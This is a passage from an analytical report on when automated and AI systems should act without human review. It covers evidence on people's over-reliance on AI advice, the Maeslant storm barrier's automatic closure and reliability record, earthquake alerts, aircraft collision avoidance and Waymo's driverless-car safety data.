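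With the X-ray view, people and AI together had a median accuracy of 0.70, below the 0.75 the AI would have scored alone. With the map, their median accuracy was 0.88, the same as without AI. The X-ray view did help people point to where their chosen target was. Liu and colleagues think its realism and an illusion of closeness encouraged people to accept bad suggestions. A lifelike 3D view of the fire could have the same effect on the duty officer.

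People may also trust what they see over what they know. In the navigation tasks of *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants knew from the start that wrong directions always pointed the opposite way from the right one. Many still struggled to reject a direction that looked right from where they stood, and some refused correct detours because they hoped the direct way would work. Residents who see a clear road west may likewise refuse an order to drive east.

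### Cardiac arrest alerts in a live dispatch centre

The best evidence from real emergencies is a randomised trial that ran in Copenhagen for 16 months in 2018 and 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). Software analysed live emergency calls and estimated whether the patient's heart had stopped. When it flagged a suspected arrest, it showed the dispatcher an alert in half the cases and only recorded the alert in the other half.

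The final comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, all of which the software had flagged. Dispatchers who were shown the alert recognised 93.1 per cent of their cases, missing 22 of 318 even though the alert was correct. Those who were not shown it recognised 90.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alert didn't lead dispatchers to recognise arrests sooner either, although the software was about 20 seconds faster than they were.

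One likely reason is that about 82 per cent of alerts were false, so a dispatcher who dismissed one was usually right. The software correctly cleared 97.4 per cent of calls that were not cardiac arrests, but fewer than 1 call in 100 was an arrest, so false alerts outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*.

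Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent a full cardiac response to 1,519 more false alarms, or about 28 false alarms for each extra arrest. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 per cent. Whether the software should send ambulances by itself depends on how many of those extra patients would survive and who would wait longer while the crews are out.

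### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, and some had an AI assistant they could consult. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half of the trials.

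In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a good average can therefore benefit from accepting its advice uncritically, even though doing so makes that person nearly useless as a check on it.

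AI Productivity's *UPenn Study* reports that the 359 people in one experiment followed the assistant 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, people accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it made errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were given both feedback and payment for correct answers.

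These people had chosen to ask for help, perhaps because they were already unsure. A duty officer gets a recommendation without asking, and she knows her county better than most people know logic puzzles, so she could well catch a larger share of the bad advice.

| Study | Task | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, flat map | Pick a target in 20 seconds | About 76% | About 17% at most |
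| Liu and colleagues, X-ray view | The same | About 53% | About 33% at most |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Reasoning questions | About 20% at most | About 7% at most |
| Blomberg and colleagues | Recognise a cardiac arrest | Not available | 7% |

Blomberg and colleagues pooled the false alerts that dispatchers saw with those the system hid, so their figures don't give a catch rate. The rates from Liu and colleagues' study are approximate because they exclude trials in which people ran out of time.

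The false override rates are well above the 2 per cent in the county's example. With the flat-map rates and the costs of a slow fire, the review threshold would rise from 4 per cent to about 19 per cent. A 20-second target task is not a sound basis for county policy, but a county that measures the errors its officers catch and not their false overrides could badly overestimate the value of review.

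*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will agree with it often and score well, yet cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Subtracting the false override rate from the catch rate measures that ability. The difference is about 59 points for the flat map, 20 for the X-ray view and 13 for the chatbot, and would be zero for someone choosing at random.

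### Explanations, stated confidence and AI-made maps

Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that explanations often increased the acceptance of bad advice, although designers often hope they will help reviewers spot errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. Text explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind for people with no experience of AI, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A fluent paragraph about why the eastern road is safe may therefore persuade a new duty officer even if the road is dangerous.

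Showing the system's confidence looks more useful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared people's reliance on AI before and after adding various aids. People followed correct suggestions more and wrong ones less when they saw confidence levels, while detailed reasoning produced no immediate change. Confidence levels can only help if they are accurate.

A map could show uncertainty as a shaded band around the fire's predicted edge. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) compared one group shown maps with uncertainty to another shown maps without it. Participants rated each map on twelve adjectives that describe trust. Such ratings can show whether shading makes a map seem less trustworthy, but an officer also needs the shading to show her where to check.

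Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hazard Mapper*, built a system of AI agents that redesigns hazard maps for Japanese municipalities, and tested its maps on 24 people with little or no experience of hazard mapping. Each person answered questions and planned evacuation routes with an official map of one district and an AI-made map of another. Average accuracy was 75 per cent with the AI-made maps and 66 per cent with the official ones, and the tasks took about 20 minutes instead of 26.5. Twenty of the 24 preferred the AI-made maps.

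Three of those twenty at first doubted that an AI-made hazard map was reliable. Their doubts eased when the researchers explained that the data came from public offices and that ordinary mapping software drew the final image. The explanation was true and relevant, but it gave them no way to find a mistake in the map. Wu and colleagues didn't plant errors in the maps, so their study can't rule out that a clearer map would also be more convincing when a flood zone is missing. Some participants worried that the simplification had removed something important, and a hazard expert the researchers interviewed wanted human supervision and clear responsibility for the result.

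In *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025), participants reliably identified the real map when they saw it beside a synthetic one, but struggled with images in the style of Swisstopo, Switzerland's national mapping agency. Broken lines and distorted symbols were among the signs that a map was synthetic. An emergency office would have no real map of a current fire to compare with the synthetic one.

### What laboratory stakes and short exposure leave out

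The participants in Liu's experiment earned an extra 20 cents each time they made the best choice, and their bad choices harmed no one. An officer who could lose her job or cause deaths may check advice more carefully. She may also reject good advice because she fears the blame, or approve bad advice because she can blame the software. A laboratory experiment with small payments can't show which of these effects would be strongest.

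Experiments also contain far more errors than a working system should. In Liu's study, three in eight suggestions were poor. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones, a ratio chosen to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. People who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert that the county's officer lacks, so she may catch a smaller share of errors than they do.

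Most of these sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short for boredom, lost skills or a habit of approving everything to develop, or to show whether trust recovers after a failure. The Copenhagen trial ran for much longer, with professionals and real patients, but it tested a warning, not a system that sends the ambulance. Critical-care dispatchers studied in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) were reluctant to take ready-made suggestions about whom to send, and thought oversight would be meaningful only if the person overseeing the system had reviewed the call information.

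How researchers deliver the advice also matters. Shaw told PsyPost that showing people a hypothetical AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The county could avoid both problems by testing its own officers on its own screens, in drills that mix wrong recommendations with correct ones. If an officer catches about 60 per cent of errors, a test with about 90 planted errors would usually estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Spreading the errors over a year of drills would make the test more realistic, because officers who expect one in every session will check more carefully than usual.

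## Records of flood barriers, earthquake alerts and aircraft systems that act alone

The people in those experiments could nearly always reject the machine's advice. Some automatic systems, however, have made high-stakes spatial decisions for years without prior human approval. They close flood barriers, warn cities of earthquakes and pull fighter aircraft out of dives. Most use fixed rules or physical models rather than learned models. The software compares a forecast or measurement with a set limit and carries out a pre-planned action when the limit is passed. The records of these systems are weak evidence of how a language-model agent would perform in the county, but they show what engineers required before removing people from a decision and how far the systems met those requirements.

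### How the Maeslant barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier stands near Hook of Holland, on the canal that links Rotterdam to the North Sea. Its two gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass. To close the canal, the control software floods the docks and opens their doors. Motor units then push the floating gates into the channel, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom.

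The Dutch agency Rijkswaterstaat runs the Maeslant Barrier. According to its page *Maeslant Barrier*, the barrier closes when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, measured from a Dutch reference point close to average sea level. The decision software, according to its developer CGI, uses readings from nearby weather stations and buoys to recalculate the expected levels every ten minutes. If either level exceeds its limit, the software starts the closure itself.

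The 3.0-metre limit includes a safety margin. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, estimates that Rotterdam's inner flood defences would probably fail at 3.6 metres. The 60-centimetre margin allows for forecast errors, for river water that collects behind the closed gates and for wind that piles it up there. The thesis assumes a standard forecast error of 20 centimetres. If errors follow a normal distribution, only about one in 700 storms that reach 3.6 metres would be forecast to stay below 3.0 metres.

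The software also has to decide when to close the gates. If the Rhine is carrying more than 6,000 cubic metres of water a second, the software closes them around low tide, which leaves more room behind them for the river water.

### Why the designers left people out

The barrier takes about two and a half hours on average to close, and the forecast has to come well before that, so a person would have time to read it and press a button. Speed was therefore not the reason for automating the closure.

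The barrier's designers thought people were too unreliable. According to CGI, a vendor, a person gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, whereas a wrong decision to leave the barrier open was acceptable only once in 100,000 times. CGI calls the human figure scientifically proven but cites no study. The Health and Safety Executive's planning figures put human error much higher, at one failure in ten or, at best, one in 100.

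The whole closure, including every pump, motor and door, was supposed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. On either estimate, human error would account for too much of that limit. An operator who erred once in 1,000 times would reach it even if the machinery never failed. Mooyaart reports that the contractor therefore designed a completely automatic procedure.

CGI says testing the software to that standard would have taken at least 2,000 years, so the developers relied on fault trees, design and code inspections, fault-tolerant computers and automated tests. CGI now reports a reliability above 99.995 per cent per operation, or fewer than one failure in 20,000 operations. That figure alone doesn't establish a failure rate as low as one in 100,000.

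### From one failure in 1,000 to one in 100

Soon after the barrier opened in 1997, experts at Rijkswaterstaat said it was not meeting its reliability target. According to Mooyaart, the agency then ordered a new analysis, and in 2003 the consultancy NRG estimated that the barrier would fail to close about once in ten requests, 100 times as often as the design allowed.

Much of the gap came from the designers' assumptions. They had assigned one failure probability to all the software tasks combined. NRG estimated each task separately, and even its lowest figure for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The designers had also assumed that the barrier would have a first-rate safety organisation, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

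Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reduce the barrier's chance of failure to one in 1,000 and asked what a weaker requirement would involve. A 2006 study found that allowing one failure in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, and the agency adopted the one-in-100 limit. Loosening a safety limit because a system has missed it is usually a bad sign, but the agency at least calculated the effect on flood levels first, and the dikes could make up for part of the barrier's weakness. A county has no similar backup if its evacuation software falls short.

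Even the weaker target was hard to reach. Rijkswaterstaat reorganised its maintenance around the calculated risks and formally counted on staff to repair hardware or software faults during a closure. The official failure rate now depends on these repairs, even though the designers had removed people from the decision. When flooding threatens, a team watches the automatic process and can take over by hand. Rijkswaterstaat's contract notice *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* provides for two team members at the barrier during storm seasons between October 2023 and April 2025.

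The barrier still needs no human approval to close, but the original case against human decisions has weakened. An operator who errs once in 1,000 times would use only a tenth of the new allowance. If the Health and Safety Executive's figures are more accurate, however, even an excellent operator would use all of it.

### Causes of failure missing from the calculation

The failure rate comes from a fault tree of more than 1,200 pages. In its 2022 statutory assessment, Rijkswaterstaat itself complained that outsiders could not verify it. In a Delft master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, Waasdorp (2025) selected three gaps in the calculation to study: unlisted events, parts that wear out although the model mostly assumes constant failure rates, and repairs by staff whose success rates have not been checked against real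 performance.

The third gap matters most for a system described as working without people. Waasdorp used error rates from a standard handbook to compare three levels of training. By this estimate, the barrier would fail to close in about 0.4 per cent of requests with well-trained staff, 1 per cent with ordinary training and 9 per cent with poor training. The calculation is simple, and Waasdorp treats it as exploratory, but poor training alone would raise the failure rate to nine times the legal limit with no change to the software. Maintenance can also introduce faults that go unnoticed. In one case, staff serviced a water pump without testing it afterwards and discovered it was broken only when they needed it.

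Waasdorp approached nine experts to estimate the unlisted events, and four gave full answers. They disagreed widely. One thought conditions in a severe storm might double the chance of failure, while another thought human decisions made the barrier safer. Their combined answers gave a failure probability of 31 to 34 per cent, which Waasdorp says nobody should take literally.

Another reason to disregard that number is that the published results match a formula that counts the barrier's existing 1 per cent failure rate again for each of 36 events. Under that formula, 36 events with no effect would still produce a failure rate of 30 per cent. The experts typically estimated that each event would add about 5 per cent of the existing rate. Adding up those increases would raise the failure rate from 1 per cent to a little under 3 per cent, which would still break the legal limit.

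Some of the events that Waasdorp dismissed are also worth reconsidering. Waasdorp's thesis estimates a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance per event of a critical error in the weather forecast or data and treats this as negligible, although the upper figure equals the entire failure probability that the law allows the barrier.

Waasdorp concludes that the missing events could raise the estimated failure rate about tenfold or cut it by up to half. Evidence from four experts and a handbook isn't enough to determine which, but the range is too wide for anyone to quote "one in 100" as a measurement.

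### How much of Rotterdam's flood risk comes from failure to close

Mooyaart examined how much a failed closure matters compared with everything else that could flood Rotterdam. The model generates 100 million random storms, varying the surge, its duration, the tide and the flow of the Rhine. For each storm, it calculates whether the barrier stays open, fails to close, collapses or closes properly, and whether the water at Rotterdam rises above 3.6 metres.

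| Cause of dangerous water at Rotterdam | Events per 100,000 years if 1 closure in 100 fails | Events per 100,000 years if 1 closure in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier fails to close | 10 | 1 |
| River water builds up behind closed gates | 2 | 2 |
| A forecast error leaves the barrier open | 1 | 1 |
| The barrier collapses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total in the model | 14 | 4.2 |

The separate causes are rounded, so the middle column doesn't add up exactly. With no barrier, the total would be about 1,000.

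Failure to close therefore accounts for more than 70 per cent of the flood frequency. In this model, the forecast that triggers the closure is a much smaller source of failure than the steps between the decision and the gates settling on the bottom. An evacuation system could similarly judge a fire correctly but fail to sound the sirens.

Making closures ten times as reliable would cut the flood frequency only to about a third of its current level. River water behind the closed gates would then be the largest cause, at 48 per cent. The city floods in those cases even though the system works as designed, so making it more reliable would not prevent them.

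This model takes the one-in-100 failure rate as an input rather than calculating it. If NRG's old estimate of one in ten were still right, failed closures alone would cause dangerous water levels about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. Mooyaart also assumes that the equipment is equally likely to fail in any storm, although violent weather could damage it or keep repair staff away.

The economically best requirement can also change. Mooyaart calculates that an increase in risk equivalent to about 25 centimetres of sea-level rise could make it ten times stricter, which would return it to roughly the figure that Rijkswaterstaat gave up.

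### Proving things about the control software

The barrier's software is due for replacement, so Rijkswaterstaat wants a complete and correct description of what the new version must do. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) covers the program that works the pumps, valves and dock doors. A separate program decides when to close the barrier. The paper uses formal verification, a mathematical check that a model of the software obeys a given rule in every state the model can reach.

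The researchers translated a design document containing 15,000 lines of low-level code into a model with about 500 trillion possible states, then checked 40 properties. One was that the step "open door" finishes only when at least two switches indicate that the dock door is open. Thirty-six properties held immediately. Others held after the researchers refined the model or reworded the requirement, and one was fundamentally wrong. The researchers also found a design error that let the software respond to the failure of some pumps by switching on more of the others than the power supply allows. Testers could easily miss this error because it appears only after pumps have failed.

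To keep the calculation manageable, Beers and colleagues limited the proof to a selection of water levels and left out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. They also checked a model of the design, and the installed program may differ from it. Earlier researchers found such differences in the decision software when they compared the code that detects excessive water levels, and so triggers the barrier, with its formal specification.

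The method suits this software because engineers can write down what each pump should do in each phase. They have no similar list of the correct evacuation for every fire.

### One automatic storm closure in 26 years

The Maeslantkering closed in storms in 2007 and 2018, but Blik op Nieuws' *Maeslantkering sluit vanwege hoge waterstand vanuit zee* quotes Rijkswaterstaat as saying it had temporarily lowered the closing limit both times to test the systems. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, describe all closures before December 2023 as tests or the result of an operator's intervention.

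During storm Pia on 21 December 2023, the barrier closed automatically at its normal limit for the first time since 1997, according to Rijkswaterstaat's official report on the storm, *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023 storm Pia*. All the other Dutch storm surge barriers also closed during the storm.

This success is almost worthless as statistical evidence, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. By the rule of three, about 300 closures without a failure are needed to show a failure rate below one in 100. Mooyaart's storm model implies that the sea passes 3.0 metres about once in 16 years, so that many closures would take about 4,800 years. Test closures provide useful evidence about the gates and motors, but the barrier has never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed for, which worried several of Waasdorp's experts.

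The equipment in the Dutch flood barriers is ageing. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the six barriers, which it doesn't name, did not meet their legal requirements in 2025. Harold van Waveren, a senior Rijkswaterstaat adviser, blamed a maintenance backlog that includes old software, and said staff were now watching the barriers more closely. In September 2026 the government's Delta Commissioner, who oversees long-term flood planning, called for planning to start soon on replacing the Maeslant barrier, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*.

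A system that acts alone needs this kind of attention for as long as it runs. The county's planner would probably get less of it, because an emergency office that buys software to save labour is unlikely to keep a repair team for it for decades.

### People first at the Eastern Scheldt

At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, south of Rotterdam, people decide when to close the barrier, and automatic closure is the backup. In principle, automatic closure with people as the backup can be equally good at preventing a missed closure, because in both arrangements the barrier stays open only if both fail.

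When staff decide first whether to close a barrier, the automatic backup can wait until it is clear that they have not acted, so it should rarely close the barrier needlessly. Staff also practise the decision in every storm. When the automatic system acts first, staff have to notice that it has failed, find the fault and fix it while the water rises. Bainbridge's warning about operators who are left with only the hardest cases applies to them.

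The two barriers also fail differently. The Maeslant barrier closes a single opening 360 metres wide, while the Eastern Scheldt barrier has 62 openings, each with its own gate, so one stuck gate leaves 61 working. But Mooyaart points out that water rushing through a single gap can damage the rest of the structure by eroding the bed or making gates vibrate.

People can also follow formal rules when they make decisions. Beers and colleagues mention that earlier researchers formally verified the decision procedure for closing the Eastern Scheldt barrier. A county could likewise write down when its officer should order an evacuation and check those rules for gaps and contradictions, even if it never automates them.

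### Earthquakes, dives and absent pilots

Other systems act alone because nobody could review the decision in time. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for the US west coast, detects the first waves near an earthquake's source and warns people further away before the stronger shaking arrives. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 70 kilometres away in about 20 seconds. If detection and delivery take 8 seconds, residents have 12 seconds of warning, and a human review that took 12 seconds would leave them none.

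Under the review formula, acting alone then has the lower expected loss, however often the system is wrong. But not every warning is worth sending, so the designers have to choose how much predicted shaking justifies an alert. Like a fire service, they have to balance missed events against false alarms. A low threshold is easier to defend here because the advice is to drop, take cover and hold on, and someone who does that needlessly loses only a minute.

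The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on a similar timescale. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has blacked out or lost track of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control. An aircraft diving straight down at 250 metres a second from 1,500 metres would hit the ground in six seconds, and the recovery takes up part of that time.

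The software waits until the last moment at which it can still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Acting earlier would give more margin, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose and about to pull up themselves. Each needless interruption would give them a reason to distrust the system or switch it off. Waiting gives the pilot every chance to act first, and by the time the software intervenes, the pilot has usually run out of time to pull up. This works only if the terrain map and the aircraft's position are right. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground with a working autopilot because the position it was using was wrong.

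If the pilot of a small aircraft fitted with Garmin's Autoland collapses, a passenger can press a button and the system will choose an airport, fly there and land. This is more than a single yes-or-no decision, because the system has to weigh weather, fuel and runway length. Autoland is still easier to justify than the difficulty of the task suggests, because the alternative is often a passenger who has never flown and who could not usefully check the choice of runway even with half an hour.

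### Which conditions an evacuation planner would meet

These systems have narrow tasks, triggers that instruments can measure, and prepared actions that do limited harm when they are unnecessary. Most also have little time to act. None meets every condition perfectly, and the county's planner meets nearly all of them less well.

| Condition | Maeslant barrier | Earthquake alert | F-16 collision avoidance | Evacuation planner |
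|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Close or stay open, and when | Warn or stay silent | Pull up or leave the pilot in control | Choose zones, routes and timing |
| Measurable trigger | Forecast water level | Predicted shaking | Predicted path meets the ground | Predicted arrival of the fire, but this doesn't determine the order |
| Limited harm from a needless action | Mostly: ships wait | Yes | Usually | No: traffic can trap people |
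| Too little time for review | No | Yes | Yes | In fast fires only |

A flood barrier has only two options, so engineers can examine both in every kind of storm. Even if the county only had to decide whether to evacuate each of its 20 zones, it would have about a million possible plans before anyone chose a route, too many for engineers to examine in every kind of fire.

The trigger is a smaller obstacle. Once the forecast at a flood barrier passes the limit, the right action follows almost automatically. In a wildfire, a model can predict when the fire will reach Zone 7, but the right evacuation order also depends on bridges, cars and traffic.

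The most serious problem is that evacuation software has no safe default when its data are poor. Issuing an order puts people on roads near a fire, and not issuing one can leave them in their homes until the fire arrives. By contrast, closing the Maeslant barrier by mistake costs the port millions of euros, according to CGI, but does not drown anyone unless the river is dangerously high.

"Safe default" can also refer to what happens when the power fails. The Maeslant barrier is weak in this respect because it rests open and needs working pumps and motors to close. The older Hollandsche IJssel barrier has gates that can drop under their own weight. Software that sounds sirens is like the Maeslant barrier, because no siren sounds if the software crashes.

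Shortage of time is the only condition that a general planner sometimes fully meets, but it is a poor reason on its own to let one act, because it makes review harder without making the plan more likely to be right. The Maeslant barrier's designers had time for review but rejected it because they believed, on thin evidence, that the machine would decide more reliably. To use that argument, a county would need to compare how reliably its officers and its software decide on the same fires.

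A much smaller system could meet most of the conditions. Suppose the county prepares an order for Zone 7 in advance, with a fixed route that officials have checked, and leaves the decision to the duty officer. As in the F-16, the software acts only at the last safe moment, sending the order if she has neither sent nor cancelled it by then. In the wildfire from the first section, the forecast at 2:14 predicted that the fire front would reach Zone 7 in about ninety minutes, at 3:44. If clearing the zone takes an hour, the software waits until 2:44. The officer then has half an hour instead of sixty seconds, which gives her time to properly review the order. If she is injured, overwhelmed or cut off, the residents still get a warning.

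If an officer fails to act in one fire in ten, the Health and Safety Executive's typical figure, and the fallback fails in one fire in 20, both fail in one fire in 200, which is the county's target for missed evacuations. It would take about 60 fires without a failure to show that the fallback fails in no more than one fire in 20, compared with about 600 to show directly that the whole system meets the target.

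The officer and the software both rely on the same forecast, so if it puts the fire two kilometres too far west, she will see no reason to hurry and the software won't register a deadline. The fallback would need its own source of information, perhaps heat sensors on the edge of the zone, and a deadline based on a pessimistic forecast. It would also need to check that the prepared route is still open, because an officer who has been silent for half an hour may be unable to act or may have just learned that the bridge is down.

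## The road record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis use learned models to make a much wider range of spatial decisions than flood barriers or collision avoidance systems, which mostly apply fixed rules to one narrow task. The taxis decide, for example, when to turn across traffic, how to pass a parked van and whether a road is closed. No human reviews a manoeuvre before the taxi makes it, and a bad one can kill someone. The taxis have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers.

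Most of the evidence concerns one company, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### Injuries over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

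| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the ranges in the table are recalculated from its crash counts. The calculation assumes the human benchmark is exact, so the ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

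The estimate has barely changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano et al., a group that includes Waymo staff. The earlier paper found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The later one covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

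Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

### Choosing the right human drivers

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

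This weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their city average is then 2.8 per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 80 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5.2. If the fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles, the reduction is 81 per cent against the weighted benchmark and 64 per cent against the city average. The weighted figure is fairer, but it depends on good local estimates of how far people drive.

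Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the about 32 per cent that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, so if human drivers fail to report some of those too, its figures understate the driverless cars' advantage.

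The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and the five areas get hardly any snow. Beating the average driver also doesn't show that the cars meet the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from behind a tall vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the German article *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026), Waymo said its car braked from about 16 miles an hour to 6 before the impact, and used a model to estimate that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at 14. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because children were leaving cars outside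 the school. Federal investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough.

Infobae also reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ordinary fleet of old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims give some evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, it had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

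Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. Braking alone would therefore prevent only about an eighth of crashes, and it would do little to prevent collisions at junctions, where Waymo's advantage is greatest.

### Too few miles to settle deaths

Waymo does not report a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over the distance it has driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed, a distance Waymo had almost reached by June.

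But at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled, according to the Tucson.com article *Data* (2026). Human benchmarks count crashes regardless of fault, so this one must count too. With one fatal crash in 271 million miles, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Bringing the bound down to 1.09 would take about 435 million miles in total with no second death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo claims in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), that would take at least nine more months.

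Even this calculation is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. The large fall in serious injuries means there are probably fewer deaths on city streets too, but not necessarily on freeways.

### An outside count of the crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a more independent study, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contact as a crash, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

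IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 passed that test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68 per cent, or roughly 60 to 76 per cent allowing for chance. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

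The results varied more by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but counts only injury crashes. The gap may also be partly because Waymo weights towards busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage.

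They also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. If the cars frequently braked for no reason, one would expect following drivers to hit them more often.

The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the distance they drive. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Even so, three methods with different weaknesses have produced the same result, so I would treat it as established that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the streets where they operate.

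### School buses and other mistakes without injuries

A crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Austin's school district had recorded 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses by 1 December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them happened after a software update that Waymo said had fixed the problem.

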